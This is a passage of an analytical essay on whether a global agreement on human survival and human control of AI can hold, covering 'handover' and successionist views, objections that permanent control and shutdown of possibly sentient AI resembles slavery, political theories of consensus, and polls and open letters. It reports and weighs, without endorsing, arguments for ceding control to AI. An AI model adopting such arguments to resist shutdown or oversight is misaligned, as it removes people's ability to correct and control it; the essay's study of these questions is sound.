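A larger group accepts the goal of survival but gives up human control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to a benevolent AI. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. He ranks survival first, as the argument asks, and for that reason has resigned himself to losing human control, which is also part of the survival standard.

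The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, is more enthusiastic about giving up control, provided the AI is fully aligned, meaning that it reliably wants what is good for people. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it met this condition, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He rejects human control as a permanent goal but could presumably accept it until then, so he need not object to a red line on systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

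The dispute became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both warned against a "handover" or a loss of "agency and control".

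Senior executives at three competing companies now say publicly that humans should keep control, which is some evidence for step 2, the claim that the parties really hold the goal. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's denial and thinks support for handover is a fair inference from his earlier writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, but argues that the companies have no workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping control of it. If he's right, an executive can sincerely oppose handover, and sign a statement of principle against it, while still heading toward it.

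### How common these views are among AI researchers

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks AI researchers directly whether they would accept replacement. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and bloggers who talk to researchers.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, described several such conversations to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. A man at one workshop told her he worried less about what would happen to people than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Another influential figure said he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun found these views alarming, but she doesn't think they are common in the companies.

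Teslo also thinks that successionism is uncommon and that most people in the field want humanity to survive, but she found support for handover alarmingly common. According to Williams, she put it at 30–40% of the AI safety community, and higher inside the companies. This is one observer's guess, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay.

The more dramatic claims need some caution. Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes further than the article, which describes some of those figures as "pretty okay" with the idea. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this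 as a wish for machines to replace people. It might also have been an offhand joke about evolution, and we can't tell which from one sentence.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a reason to expect the number of successionists to grow. People who build AI while thinking it could kill everyone feel uncomfortable, and want a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. Most find a milder story, such as that it's better for the good guys to build it first. Successionism is a less common way to relieve the same discomfort, but the pressure to find such a story increases as advanced AI gets closer.

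Together, the reports suggest that committed successionists are a small minority and that many more people are willing to give up control under some conditions. Even a small minority could matter, because very few people can build the most advanced systems, and those same people would have to run the tests, report the failures and obey an order to stop.

### Leaving the end to God

Religious objections, by contrast, could be held by a great many people, few of whom build AI. In 2009 John Shimkus, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told a hearing on climate change that the Earth would end only when God declared it over, and that man would not destroy it. He thought God had already ruled out extinction, citing the promise to Noah in Genesis. Somebody who reasons this way about AI shares the goal of avoiding extinction but sees no need to spend money on it.

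Other believers expect the end of the world and welcome it, because they think it will bring judgement and a better world. They don't think humanity must last as long as possible, but the ordinary prohibition on killing still applies, so they may not bring about the end themselves. According to a well-known saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, anyone holding a palm seedling when the last hour comes should plant it if he can. A Muslim who follows that advice has a reason to keep protecting people even if he thinks the hour is near.

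A few groups have concluded that violence is justified. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader preached a coming Armageddon, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Like the Gaia Liberation Front, it would be outside any agreement. Legislators like Shimkus are a much bigger difficulty, because they could vote down the budget for inspections without being hostile to the goal.

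Some religious views also affect whether people want to keep AI under human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion around the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. A worshipper would see handing decisions to that AI as obedience. Other believers already think that God rather than humanity should set the aims of human life, but most of them would regard worship of a machine as idolatry, so they could easily come to support a rule that keeps AI under human control.

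### AI systems that people might wrong

If some future AI systems can suffer, make plans and care about how their lives go, permanent human control would mean that one group of beings could direct, alter and switch off another forever, without its consent. People can object to this and still want humanity to survive. They may want humans and AI to live side by side, and think that a rule permanently putting one in charge of the other resembles slavery. Hart observed that slave-owning societies survived, so a rule that lets humanity survive may still be unfair to some of those under it.

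This objection applies only to the clause on control, not to the ban on extinction. A supporter can reply that control need not mean ownership. People lawfully restrain a dangerous patient who has full moral status, and they may reasonably restrain a powerful system while they find out whether it is safe. But doctors have to review the patient's case and release him when the danger passes, whereas the survival standard has no point at which control would end. The supporter could add an end point, or could forbid anyone to build systems with moral status, which would avoid the conflict only if people could tell which systems those were.

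Most of the public is far from accepting the objection. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 US adults, in which 72% opposed legal rights for AI. The objection is therefore unlikely to block an agreement soon. The poll is weaker evidence that the objection is mistaken, because only humans could be polled.

### Setting the dissenters aside as unreasonable

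The usual reply to all these people is that their views are unreasonable and that an agreement can go ahead without them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls allowed for this by seeking agreement only among people he called reasonable. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if the others do, and accept that honest, thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about how to live. He thought a just society had to keep unreasonable doctrines in check but did not have to win over their followers.

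Rawls's test of reasonableness concerns how people treat those who disagree with them, so a person can do well on it without wanting humanity to continue. The Gaia Liberation Front clearly fails, as does an engineer who would hand the world to an AI without asking anybody. Benatar passes because he proposes only to argue with people. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also passes because, as its name indicates, it respects other people's choices. So does a supporter of handing control to AI who would wait for public consent. It would also be odd to call someone unreasonable for objecting to human rule over conscious machines, since that person is asking for fairness.

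A supporter could narrow the definition of "reasonable" to include only people who want humans to survive and stay in control. Every reasonable view would then support the survival standard, but only by definition.

The reply saves the agreement, because a treaty on AI, like a law against murder, doesn't need everyone's approval. It can go ahead without antinatalists such as Benatar. But supporters have to give up the claim that survival and control serve every set of values. The "almost every" in Step 1 is probably true of survival if one counts the people who hold each set of values. More people hold values that permanent human control doesn't serve, and some of them work at the companies the treaty would regulate. A government can overrule antinatalists, but to enforce a limit on AI it needs either the engineers' cooperation or inspectors who can manage without it.

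## Three kinds of agreement and how stable each one is

Governments may accept survival and human control as goals for different reasons, and those reasons affect how long an agreement lasts. A government that thinks it wrong to gamble with everyone's life has a reason to keep a rule even when it could safely break it, while one that only fears its rival's response does not. Political philosophers worked out these distinctions mainly for religious and moral conflict inside democracies, and writers on AI have since borrowed them.

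### Agreement on moral grounds

On Rawls's reading in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Hobbes appealed to the fear of death because he saw no other common basis for political argument in a country split by sects and factions. Rawls thought citizens of modern democracies could find a better basis, since three centuries of constitutional government had given them some shared ideas about fairness, if not a shared religion. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine.

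His model case has three people. A religious believer supports freedom of conscience because her faith itself leads to toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports it as part of a general liberal philosophy. The third person has no such wider theory and just thinks the political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three hold the principles as moral principles, though they would explain them differently.

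Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi. His standard example was a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Sensible negotiators look for terms that neither side would gain by breaking, and make sure both sides know it. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but would abandon it if conditions changed enough.

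To tell the two apart, he used a test of stability, asking what a party would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any tolerance between them would last only until one side gained the upper hand. The believer in the model case would go on tolerating other people even if nearly everyone joined her church. An overlapping consensus therefore survives a shift in power that could end a modus vivendi.

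Rawls designed this account for the institutions of a constitutional democracy and left relations between states for a later extension. In a 1997 essay, reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he also sets aside people who see politics as a relation of friend and foe. Negotiators on AI can't be so selective about whom they deal with.

He added that an agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence about whether someone has met them. For this, he proposed relying on common sense and uncontroversial science. His condition matters a great deal for AI because whether anyone can reliably control a given AI system is often a controversial scientific question. Two governments could sincerely share a moral objection to uncontrollable AI and still have no effective agreement.

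### Peace without a shared morality

The English philosopher John Gray thought Rawls undervalued the truce. In the opening of *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he writes that liberal toleration contains two incompatible ideas: the search for a rational consensus on the best way of life, and the search for terms of peace among different ways of life. He puts Rawls in the first tradition, with Locke and Kant, and wants liberals to return to the second, that of Hobbes and Hume.

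*Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* (Rossi, 2017) explains Gray's reasoning. Gray believes that human values conflict and that people often have no rational way to rank them. Principles of justice don't avoid the problem, because deciding what a right covers means deciding whose interests weigh more. But people happen to share some basic interests, and they can agree on a settlement that protects them. Gray even used Hobbes's phrase "convenient articles of peace" to describe human rights.

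Survival looks like an obvious candidate for such an interest. Gray held that a modus vivendi aims to reconcile conflicting goods, and he denied that it aims at any supreme good, even peace. Someone who follows him could therefore support a survival agreement, but could not assume that survival comes before everything else in the bargaining.

A truce also requires the parties to want peace and to agree on what it involves. In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer points out that a warrior class might rather dominate, or die fighting, than coexist. Less extreme groups disagree about what peaceful coexistence involves, since one group may see interference in what another considers peace. Two governments could easily disagree in this way about foreign inspection of data centres.

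According to Rossi, the drawback of Gray's approach is that it gives no reason to prefer a liberal regime to an illiberal one if both keep the peace and protect basic rights. This is probably an advantage for a treaty, because a one-party state can sign it without conceding that its system is inferior.

### Agreeing on the rule and leaving out the theory

Judges have to decide many cases quickly, alongside colleagues who disagree with them about first principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that they often do this through incompletely theorized agreements. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he describes people who agree on a result and a modest reason for it without addressing the deeper theory. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for nature's own sake, for the stability of ecosystems, or because an obscure plant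 might provide a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he writes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission disagreed about which crimes deserved the most punishment, and they lacked the evidence to set detailed sentences by how well those sentences deterred crime. So they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences that courts had given.

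People keep to such agreements partly because they lose less when a decision goes against them. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein put it, since nobody has rejected their whole outlook and they may win another time. The method can still produce bad results, because everyone might agree on what a rule means even when the rule is foolish, such as a ban on anyone under twenty having a job.

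He also described the reverse case, in which people agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. For example, they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Agreements like this helped Eastern European countries adopt constitutions after communism, but Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide, warns that they can conceal large disagreements about particular cases. "Humanity should keep control of AI" is an agreement of this sort. A rule that operators must test a shutdown procedure before releasing a system is closer to the kind that interested Sunstein most. Its drafters would have less to rely on than the Sentencing Commission had, because there is no long record of ordinary practice with highly capable AI.

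Rawls and Gray asked why people keep an agreement, and Sunstein asked how much of the reasoning behind it they need to agree on. An incompletely theorized agreement could therefore also be a modus vivendi. If a government signs an agreement without giving its deeper reasons, its rival may not know whether it is acting on principle or out of fear.

### Agreement across cultures

The philosopher Charles Taylor extended Rawls's idea from the citizens of one democracy to whole civilisations. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), he imagined countries and religions agreeing on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms are right. He quoted the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who in 1949 was certain that only his own justification of human rights was sound, but was happy to agree on the rights with people who were equally certain of theirs. *A Proposal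 for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), the Carnegie Council's report on the workshop that discussed the paper, gives Taylor's example of Buddhist reverence for life and Western humanism, which support similar norms from very different outlooks.

Taylor warned that the wording of a norm can imply a philosophy. Many societies have held that killing is wrong. Saying "I have a right to life" adds that the protection belongs to me, that I have a part in enforcing it, and that in principle I can waive it. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore criticized Western legal culture as dangerously individualistic. Taylor therefore separated the legal forms from the view of human nature behind them, so that a country could adopt one without the other, though he suspected both would need changing.

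The same choice arises for human control of AI. If each nation has a right to remain in control, a nation might waive that right and hand its affairs to a machine, which a prohibition on giving up control would forbid. People who would accept a handover by consent have reason to prefer the right. Their neighbours have reason to prefer the prohibition, because they might have to live next to a nation run by a machine.

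At the same workshop, the political scientist Donald Emmerson objected that the proposal assumed a liberal democratic setting, and that authoritarian states leave little room for such a consensus to form. Officials there may endorse a norm that nobody else has had a chance to debate, which makes it hard to predict what their successors will do.

### Two rivals and one rule

Imagine two rival powers, A and B, which agree that neither will deploy an AI system it cannot shut down.

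In an overlapping consensus, A's leaders might reject the system because they think free citizens must be able to overrule whatever governs them, and B's leaders because they think rulers who give up the power to protect their people have betrayed them. Both would consider it wrong to deploy the system even if it brought victory. In a modus vivendi, each side would like the advantage but holds back because of what the other would do. In an incompletely theorized agreement, they have settled on the rule and a modest reason for it, such as that accidents are worse when nobody can stop the system, without agreeing on deeper reasons.

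A little arithmetic shows when self-interest is enough. Let *g* be what A expects to gain by breaking the rule, *q* the chance that B retaliates effectively, and *L* what that would cost A. Let *p* be the chance that A's own system escapes control, and *C* the cost to A if it does. On interest alone, A keeps the rule as long as

*g* < *qL* + *pC*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would gain 30 (*g*) by breaking the rule. B has an 80% chance (*q*) of retaliating effectively, in which case A would lose 50 (*L*). A's own system also has a 0.5% chance (*p*) of causing a disaster in which A would lose 1,000 (*C*). The expected loss from breaking the rule is 40 + 5 = 45, so A keeps it. If A then pulls so far ahead that B has only a 20% chance of retaliating effectively, the expected loss falls to 10 + 5 = 15, and A does better by breaking the rule. But if A's leaders put the chance of disaster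 at 5%, the expected loss is 10 + 50 = 60, and they keep the rule however weak B becomes.

A truce about survival can be more stable than the truce between Catholics and Protestants. A government that takes loss of control seriously has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on its rival, because its own victory could destroy it, a danger that a dominant church did not expect to face. The government loses this reason if its leaders stop believing in the danger.

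The three kinds of agreement respond differently when the facts change:

| What changes | Overlapping consensus | Modus vivendi | Incompletely theorized agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pulls far ahead | Survives | Fails, unless A fears its own system enough | Depends on A's unstated reasons |
| A new kind of system appears that the rule did not foresee | Survives if both sides' reasons still lead to the same answer | The two sides bargain again | Breaks down easily, unless somebody has authority to decide |
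| A new government takes power in B | Survives if the new leaders' outlook also supports the rule | Usually survives | Usually survives |

An overlapping consensus survives more or less by definition when A pulls ahead, because an agreement that collapsed then would fail the stability test. The test is hard for B to apply, since B needs to know today how A would behave after winning. The agreement may be unstable even if A has a moral reason to support it. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could reliably pass the test, because they might find that suppressing some people's liberties produced the most welfare overall. A utilitarian government could likewise decide that an unstoppable AI would do enough good to justify the risk.

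Suppose next that a company develops a system that runs as thousands of copies across many countries. Its operators can stop any one copy but can't be sure of stopping them all. A's leaders want to ban it because they care about citizens being able to overrule the system. B's leaders think it acceptable as long as they can keep it off their own networks. A and B agreed on the original case for different reasons, and those reasons now lead them to disagree. Under a modus vivendi, each side would push for the interpretation that suited it. Sunstein's judges would reason by analogy with settled cases, and he counted this openness to new facts as a strength. But a court can settle the question, while A and B would each choose the analogy they liked.

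A change of government does the least harm to a modus vivendi because B's new leaders still face the same rival, though they may judge *p* differently. They can also accept an incompletely theorized agreement without adopting their predecessors' philosophy. The overlapping consensus is at risk if only the old leaders believed in it. Rawls had in mind doctrines likely to last for generations, so the personal convictions of two presidents would not amount to an overlapping consensus.

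No single kind of agreement survives all three changes. An agreement that both sides keep out of both principle and interest is more likely to last, because it can continue if one of those reasons disappears.

### What AI researchers have made of these ideas

The best-known use of Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement in AI policy concerns scholars rather than states. Some researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on the dangers of much more capable future systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that the two camps can work together without settling which concern matters more. They think such an agreement makes sense when the disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical need is urgent.

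Both camps might, for example, want limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse, one to protect vulnerable groups now and the other because of what openly available AI might do later. They have already campaigned together on military AI. Both also have reason to resist hidden manipulation of citizens, either because it is an abuse today or because a future generation might use it to make its own values permanent.

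Stix and Maas acknowledge several limits. Such an agreement may be brittle, since nobody has worked out exactly what it covers and it could suddenly break down over a new question. It is also a stopgap, and by cutting an argument short it may prevent the camps from discovering a policy both would have liked better. The proposal assumes that AI issues are urgent, which some people deny. Stix and Maas worry most about an agreement that never gets beyond a phrase like "responsible AI development". That would discourage open argument about principles without producing any policy, so they recommend concrete commitments, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

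The paper's two camps mostly want to influence the same lawmakers, and neither gains much by secretly cheating the other. The paper is therefore good evidence that people can cooperate without shared reasons, but it is little evidence about whether armed rivals would keep their word.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) look for principles that whole countries could agree on. They propose that every sufficiently capable AI system should treat a set of negative rights as limits on whatever else it is doing. Negative rights, such as the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured, protect people from interference, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as health care. Drawing on both Sunstein and Rawls, they argue that countries need not agree on a religious or philosophical basis for the rights, and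 that in practice their different traditions already protect many of the same things. They also argue that even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous AI violating people's rights in their streets.

They also address the unforeseen case. An action counts as respecting human rights if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it did, and AI systems would learn to predict those judgments. This would give A and B the court they lack, provided that both accepted its authority. But Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military uses, where rivals are least likely to accept an outside judge. Negative rights may also fail to rule out a peaceful loss of control. If people gradually and willingly let machines make all their decisions, it isn't clear whose rights anyone has violated.

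Bajgar and Horenovsky also credit Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors (2020) with identifying overlapping consensus as a promising way for countries with different cultures to cooperate on AI safety. This is close to Taylor's hope, and it is just as unclear here who gets to speak for a culture.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the goal of preventing AI from killing every human carries a good deal of moral content, even though it looks thin enough to avoid controversy. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the assumption that rational people would eventually converge on one ethics. Like Gray, they want to manage conflict instead of ending it, and they recommend that communities customise AI to their own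 norms, with many centres of authority. That seems sensible for what a chatbot may say about religion, but it works much less well for a danger that crosses borders, because the community with the loosest rule could expose all the others.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) offers a partial defence, arguing that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must think one implausible, and they disagree about facts more than values. This is a fair argument about takeovers, but it does not cover people who would willingly hand over control. Disagreement about facts can also undermine the agreement, since a low estimate of *p* is enough to make A break the rule when it gets ahead.

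### Whether a truce can become something better

A sceptic could grant all this and still say that any survival agreement between rival states will be a mere truce. The United States and China don't share a political morality, and each would probably like to lead in AI. On this view, the agreement will last only until one side no longer needs it, whatever is said about a consensus of humanity.

Rawls replied to a similar charge by describing how a truce might change. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. But most people's beliefs fit together loosely, so they can come to value an arrangement without deriving it from their religion. If they later notice that the two conflict, they may adjust the religion. Each group also sees the others keeping the terms, and trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. He suggested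 that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating fairly with them for a long time.

This is a believable account of how citizens of one country might change, but several parts of it are weaker when applied to states developing AI. Rawls relied on people seeing that others intend to do their share, but a government can conceal much of its AI research. People could also see the benefit of toleration by comparing it with the religious wars. But if a rule against uncontrollable AI works, there is no catastrophe, and a sceptical minister can say there wouldn't have been one without the rule.

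The process also takes generations, and AI may change the balance of power much sooner. Until trust develops, the agreement has to work as a truce. That means keeping *q* in the inequality high, with inspections that would expose cheating early and limits that stop either side from getting too far ahead.

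## What open letters and opinion polls show about the agreement

Step 2 of the argument is that people want humanity to survive and humans to stay in control. Open letters and opinion polls are the most direct evidence for this, though most of it comes from the United States. People who cite this evidence often merge three findings: that people worry about extinction, that they would prioritize preventing it over other problems, and that they support a specific rule. Any of these can be true without the others. A truck driver might support a ban on superintelligence to protect his job without ever thinking about extinction, and an engineer who fears extinction might oppose every rule proposed so far.

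### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, but "notably not Meta", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement from the same day.

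In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

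The signatories are unusually diverse in their politics and religion. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

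Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed the 2023 statement. Tegmark thinks the new text separated people who want to reach superintelligence first, but safely, from people who don't want a race at all. Both groups could say that extinction mattered, but they disagreed about a rule, as step 3 of the argument would suggest.

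A missing signature doesn't always mean disagreement. An employee of a top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. But one commenter on Tegmark's post declined to sign because they disagreed with the statement, though they favoured trying to coordinate globally. They thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV himself told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and he called for institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice. A Catholic could accept this reasoning without thinking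 extinction is at all likely, so it is a good example of a separate moral argument for human control. But it covers only certain kinds of decision and doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### What a short text leaves unsaid

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its statement short. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might help. Signers did not have to estimate the probability of extinction, support any law or agree to give anything up. A chief executive could sign while believing that the best way to reduce the risk was to build the technology before a less careful rival did.

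In Sunstein's terms, the 2023 signatories agreed on a principle without agreeing on what it required. The 2025 signatories came closer to agreeing on a rule while leaving out the reasons. The preamble to their statement mentions unemployment, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction, but the demand mentions none of them. In the comments Hardin collected, Moore called smarter-than-human machines immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Either could have signed without believing that AI could kill everyone. Their signatures are good evidence that people with different fears can back the same demand, but rather weak evidence that they share the goal of survival.

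It is also unclear how far the signatories agree on what they are demanding. Tegmark told the press that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. In the same press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he took the proposal to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

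Mowshowitz also records an exchange with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who criticized the statement. Ball thought that preventing superintelligence would take a global body with dangerous powers, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue until somebody had proved it safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised, because he had assumed the authors added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

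Tegmark replies that the details can wait. He argues that people agreed there should be a law against child pornography before experts worked out who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. Laws do often seem to develop in that order. But most people could already recognise clear cases of what they wanted to forbid, and it is much harder to tell when an AI project becomes an attempt at superintelligence.

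According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, some researchers agreed with the core of another statement in favour of a ban but wouldn't sign it. Some objected to an ambiguous term, while others wanted the text to mention their own main concern or wanted to know how a ban would end. The organisers answer that adding text to satisfy one person would lose another. So a count of signatures can miss people who agree on the main point, while including people who disagree about nearly everything else.

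### Worry about extinction

Polls reach people who would never sign an open letter. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of US adults released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern. The wording "could potentially" also makes it easy to report concern, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly be somewhat concerned.

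When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Both could end in extinction, but only the second involves losing control of AI. Many people counted as worried about survival may therefore mainly want protection from terrorists, hostile governments or AI companies.

The worry is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that survival would stay outside ordinary politics, although a large minority of conservatives are still concerned.

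Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This suggests that governments in Asia may face less public pressure to accept limits. It doesn't show that Asians care less about survival, because people can be excited about AI and still want firm human control. We also can't infer from American polls what the Chinese public would want from a treaty.

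### Whether people would put it first

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked to rate the importance of various aims for the government's approach to AI, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, with little difference between the parties. This is the best polling evidence that ordinary Americans hold at least half of the survival standard as a goal.

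But respondents could call every aim important, and about as many said protecting workers was important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. A limit on AI might well slow growth or help a rival, and the pollsters didn't ask what people would choose in that case.

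Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, allows a closer comparison of fears. It reports online interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI", which mentioned critics' warnings of extreme risks, and then judged possible reasons not to develop it. The survey also tested their knowledge of what AI can already do. The table gives the percentage who called each reason a good one.

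| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All adults | High knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66 | 77 | 52 |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65 | 75 | 49 |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65 | 75 | 48 |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64 | 75 | 52 |
| Transformation of society and values | 61 | 66 | 50 |

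Human extinction did not stand out among respondents' reasons for not building the technology, although people who knew more about AI were much more likely to count it as a reason. Perhaps many respondents thought extinction terrible but too unlikely to matter, or perhaps they disliked the technology in general and would have agreed with almost any objection.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential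 risk scored lowest.

The method measures relative appeal, so a low score doesn't mean that people are indifferent to extinction. The test also used only three messages about extinction, and it took place almost a year before the warnings that preceded the Quinnipiac poll. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

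AI researchers don't rank extinction first either. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked them to name their single biggest worry (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of about 3,700 who answered, 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use. A researcher could name something else and still take extinction seriously, and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that the field as a whole puts survival first.

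Part of the reason may be how people think about extinction itself. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran a series of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They used a version of Parfit's thought experiment, which compares a catastrophe that kills 80% of people with one that kills everyone. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not see it as uniquely bad compared with the catastrophe that left survivors. More of them did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future.

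Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. The public's initial view therefore seems close to what Torres calls an equivalence view, and the public may support a ban on AI that kills people without wanting to make extra sacrifices for humanity's long future.

People's opinions can shift quickly when they hear the case for AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence might kill everyone. He then took questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers the same 89 people gave before and after the event. Agreement with the 2023 sentence rose only from 93% to 96%, but the median estimate of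 the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

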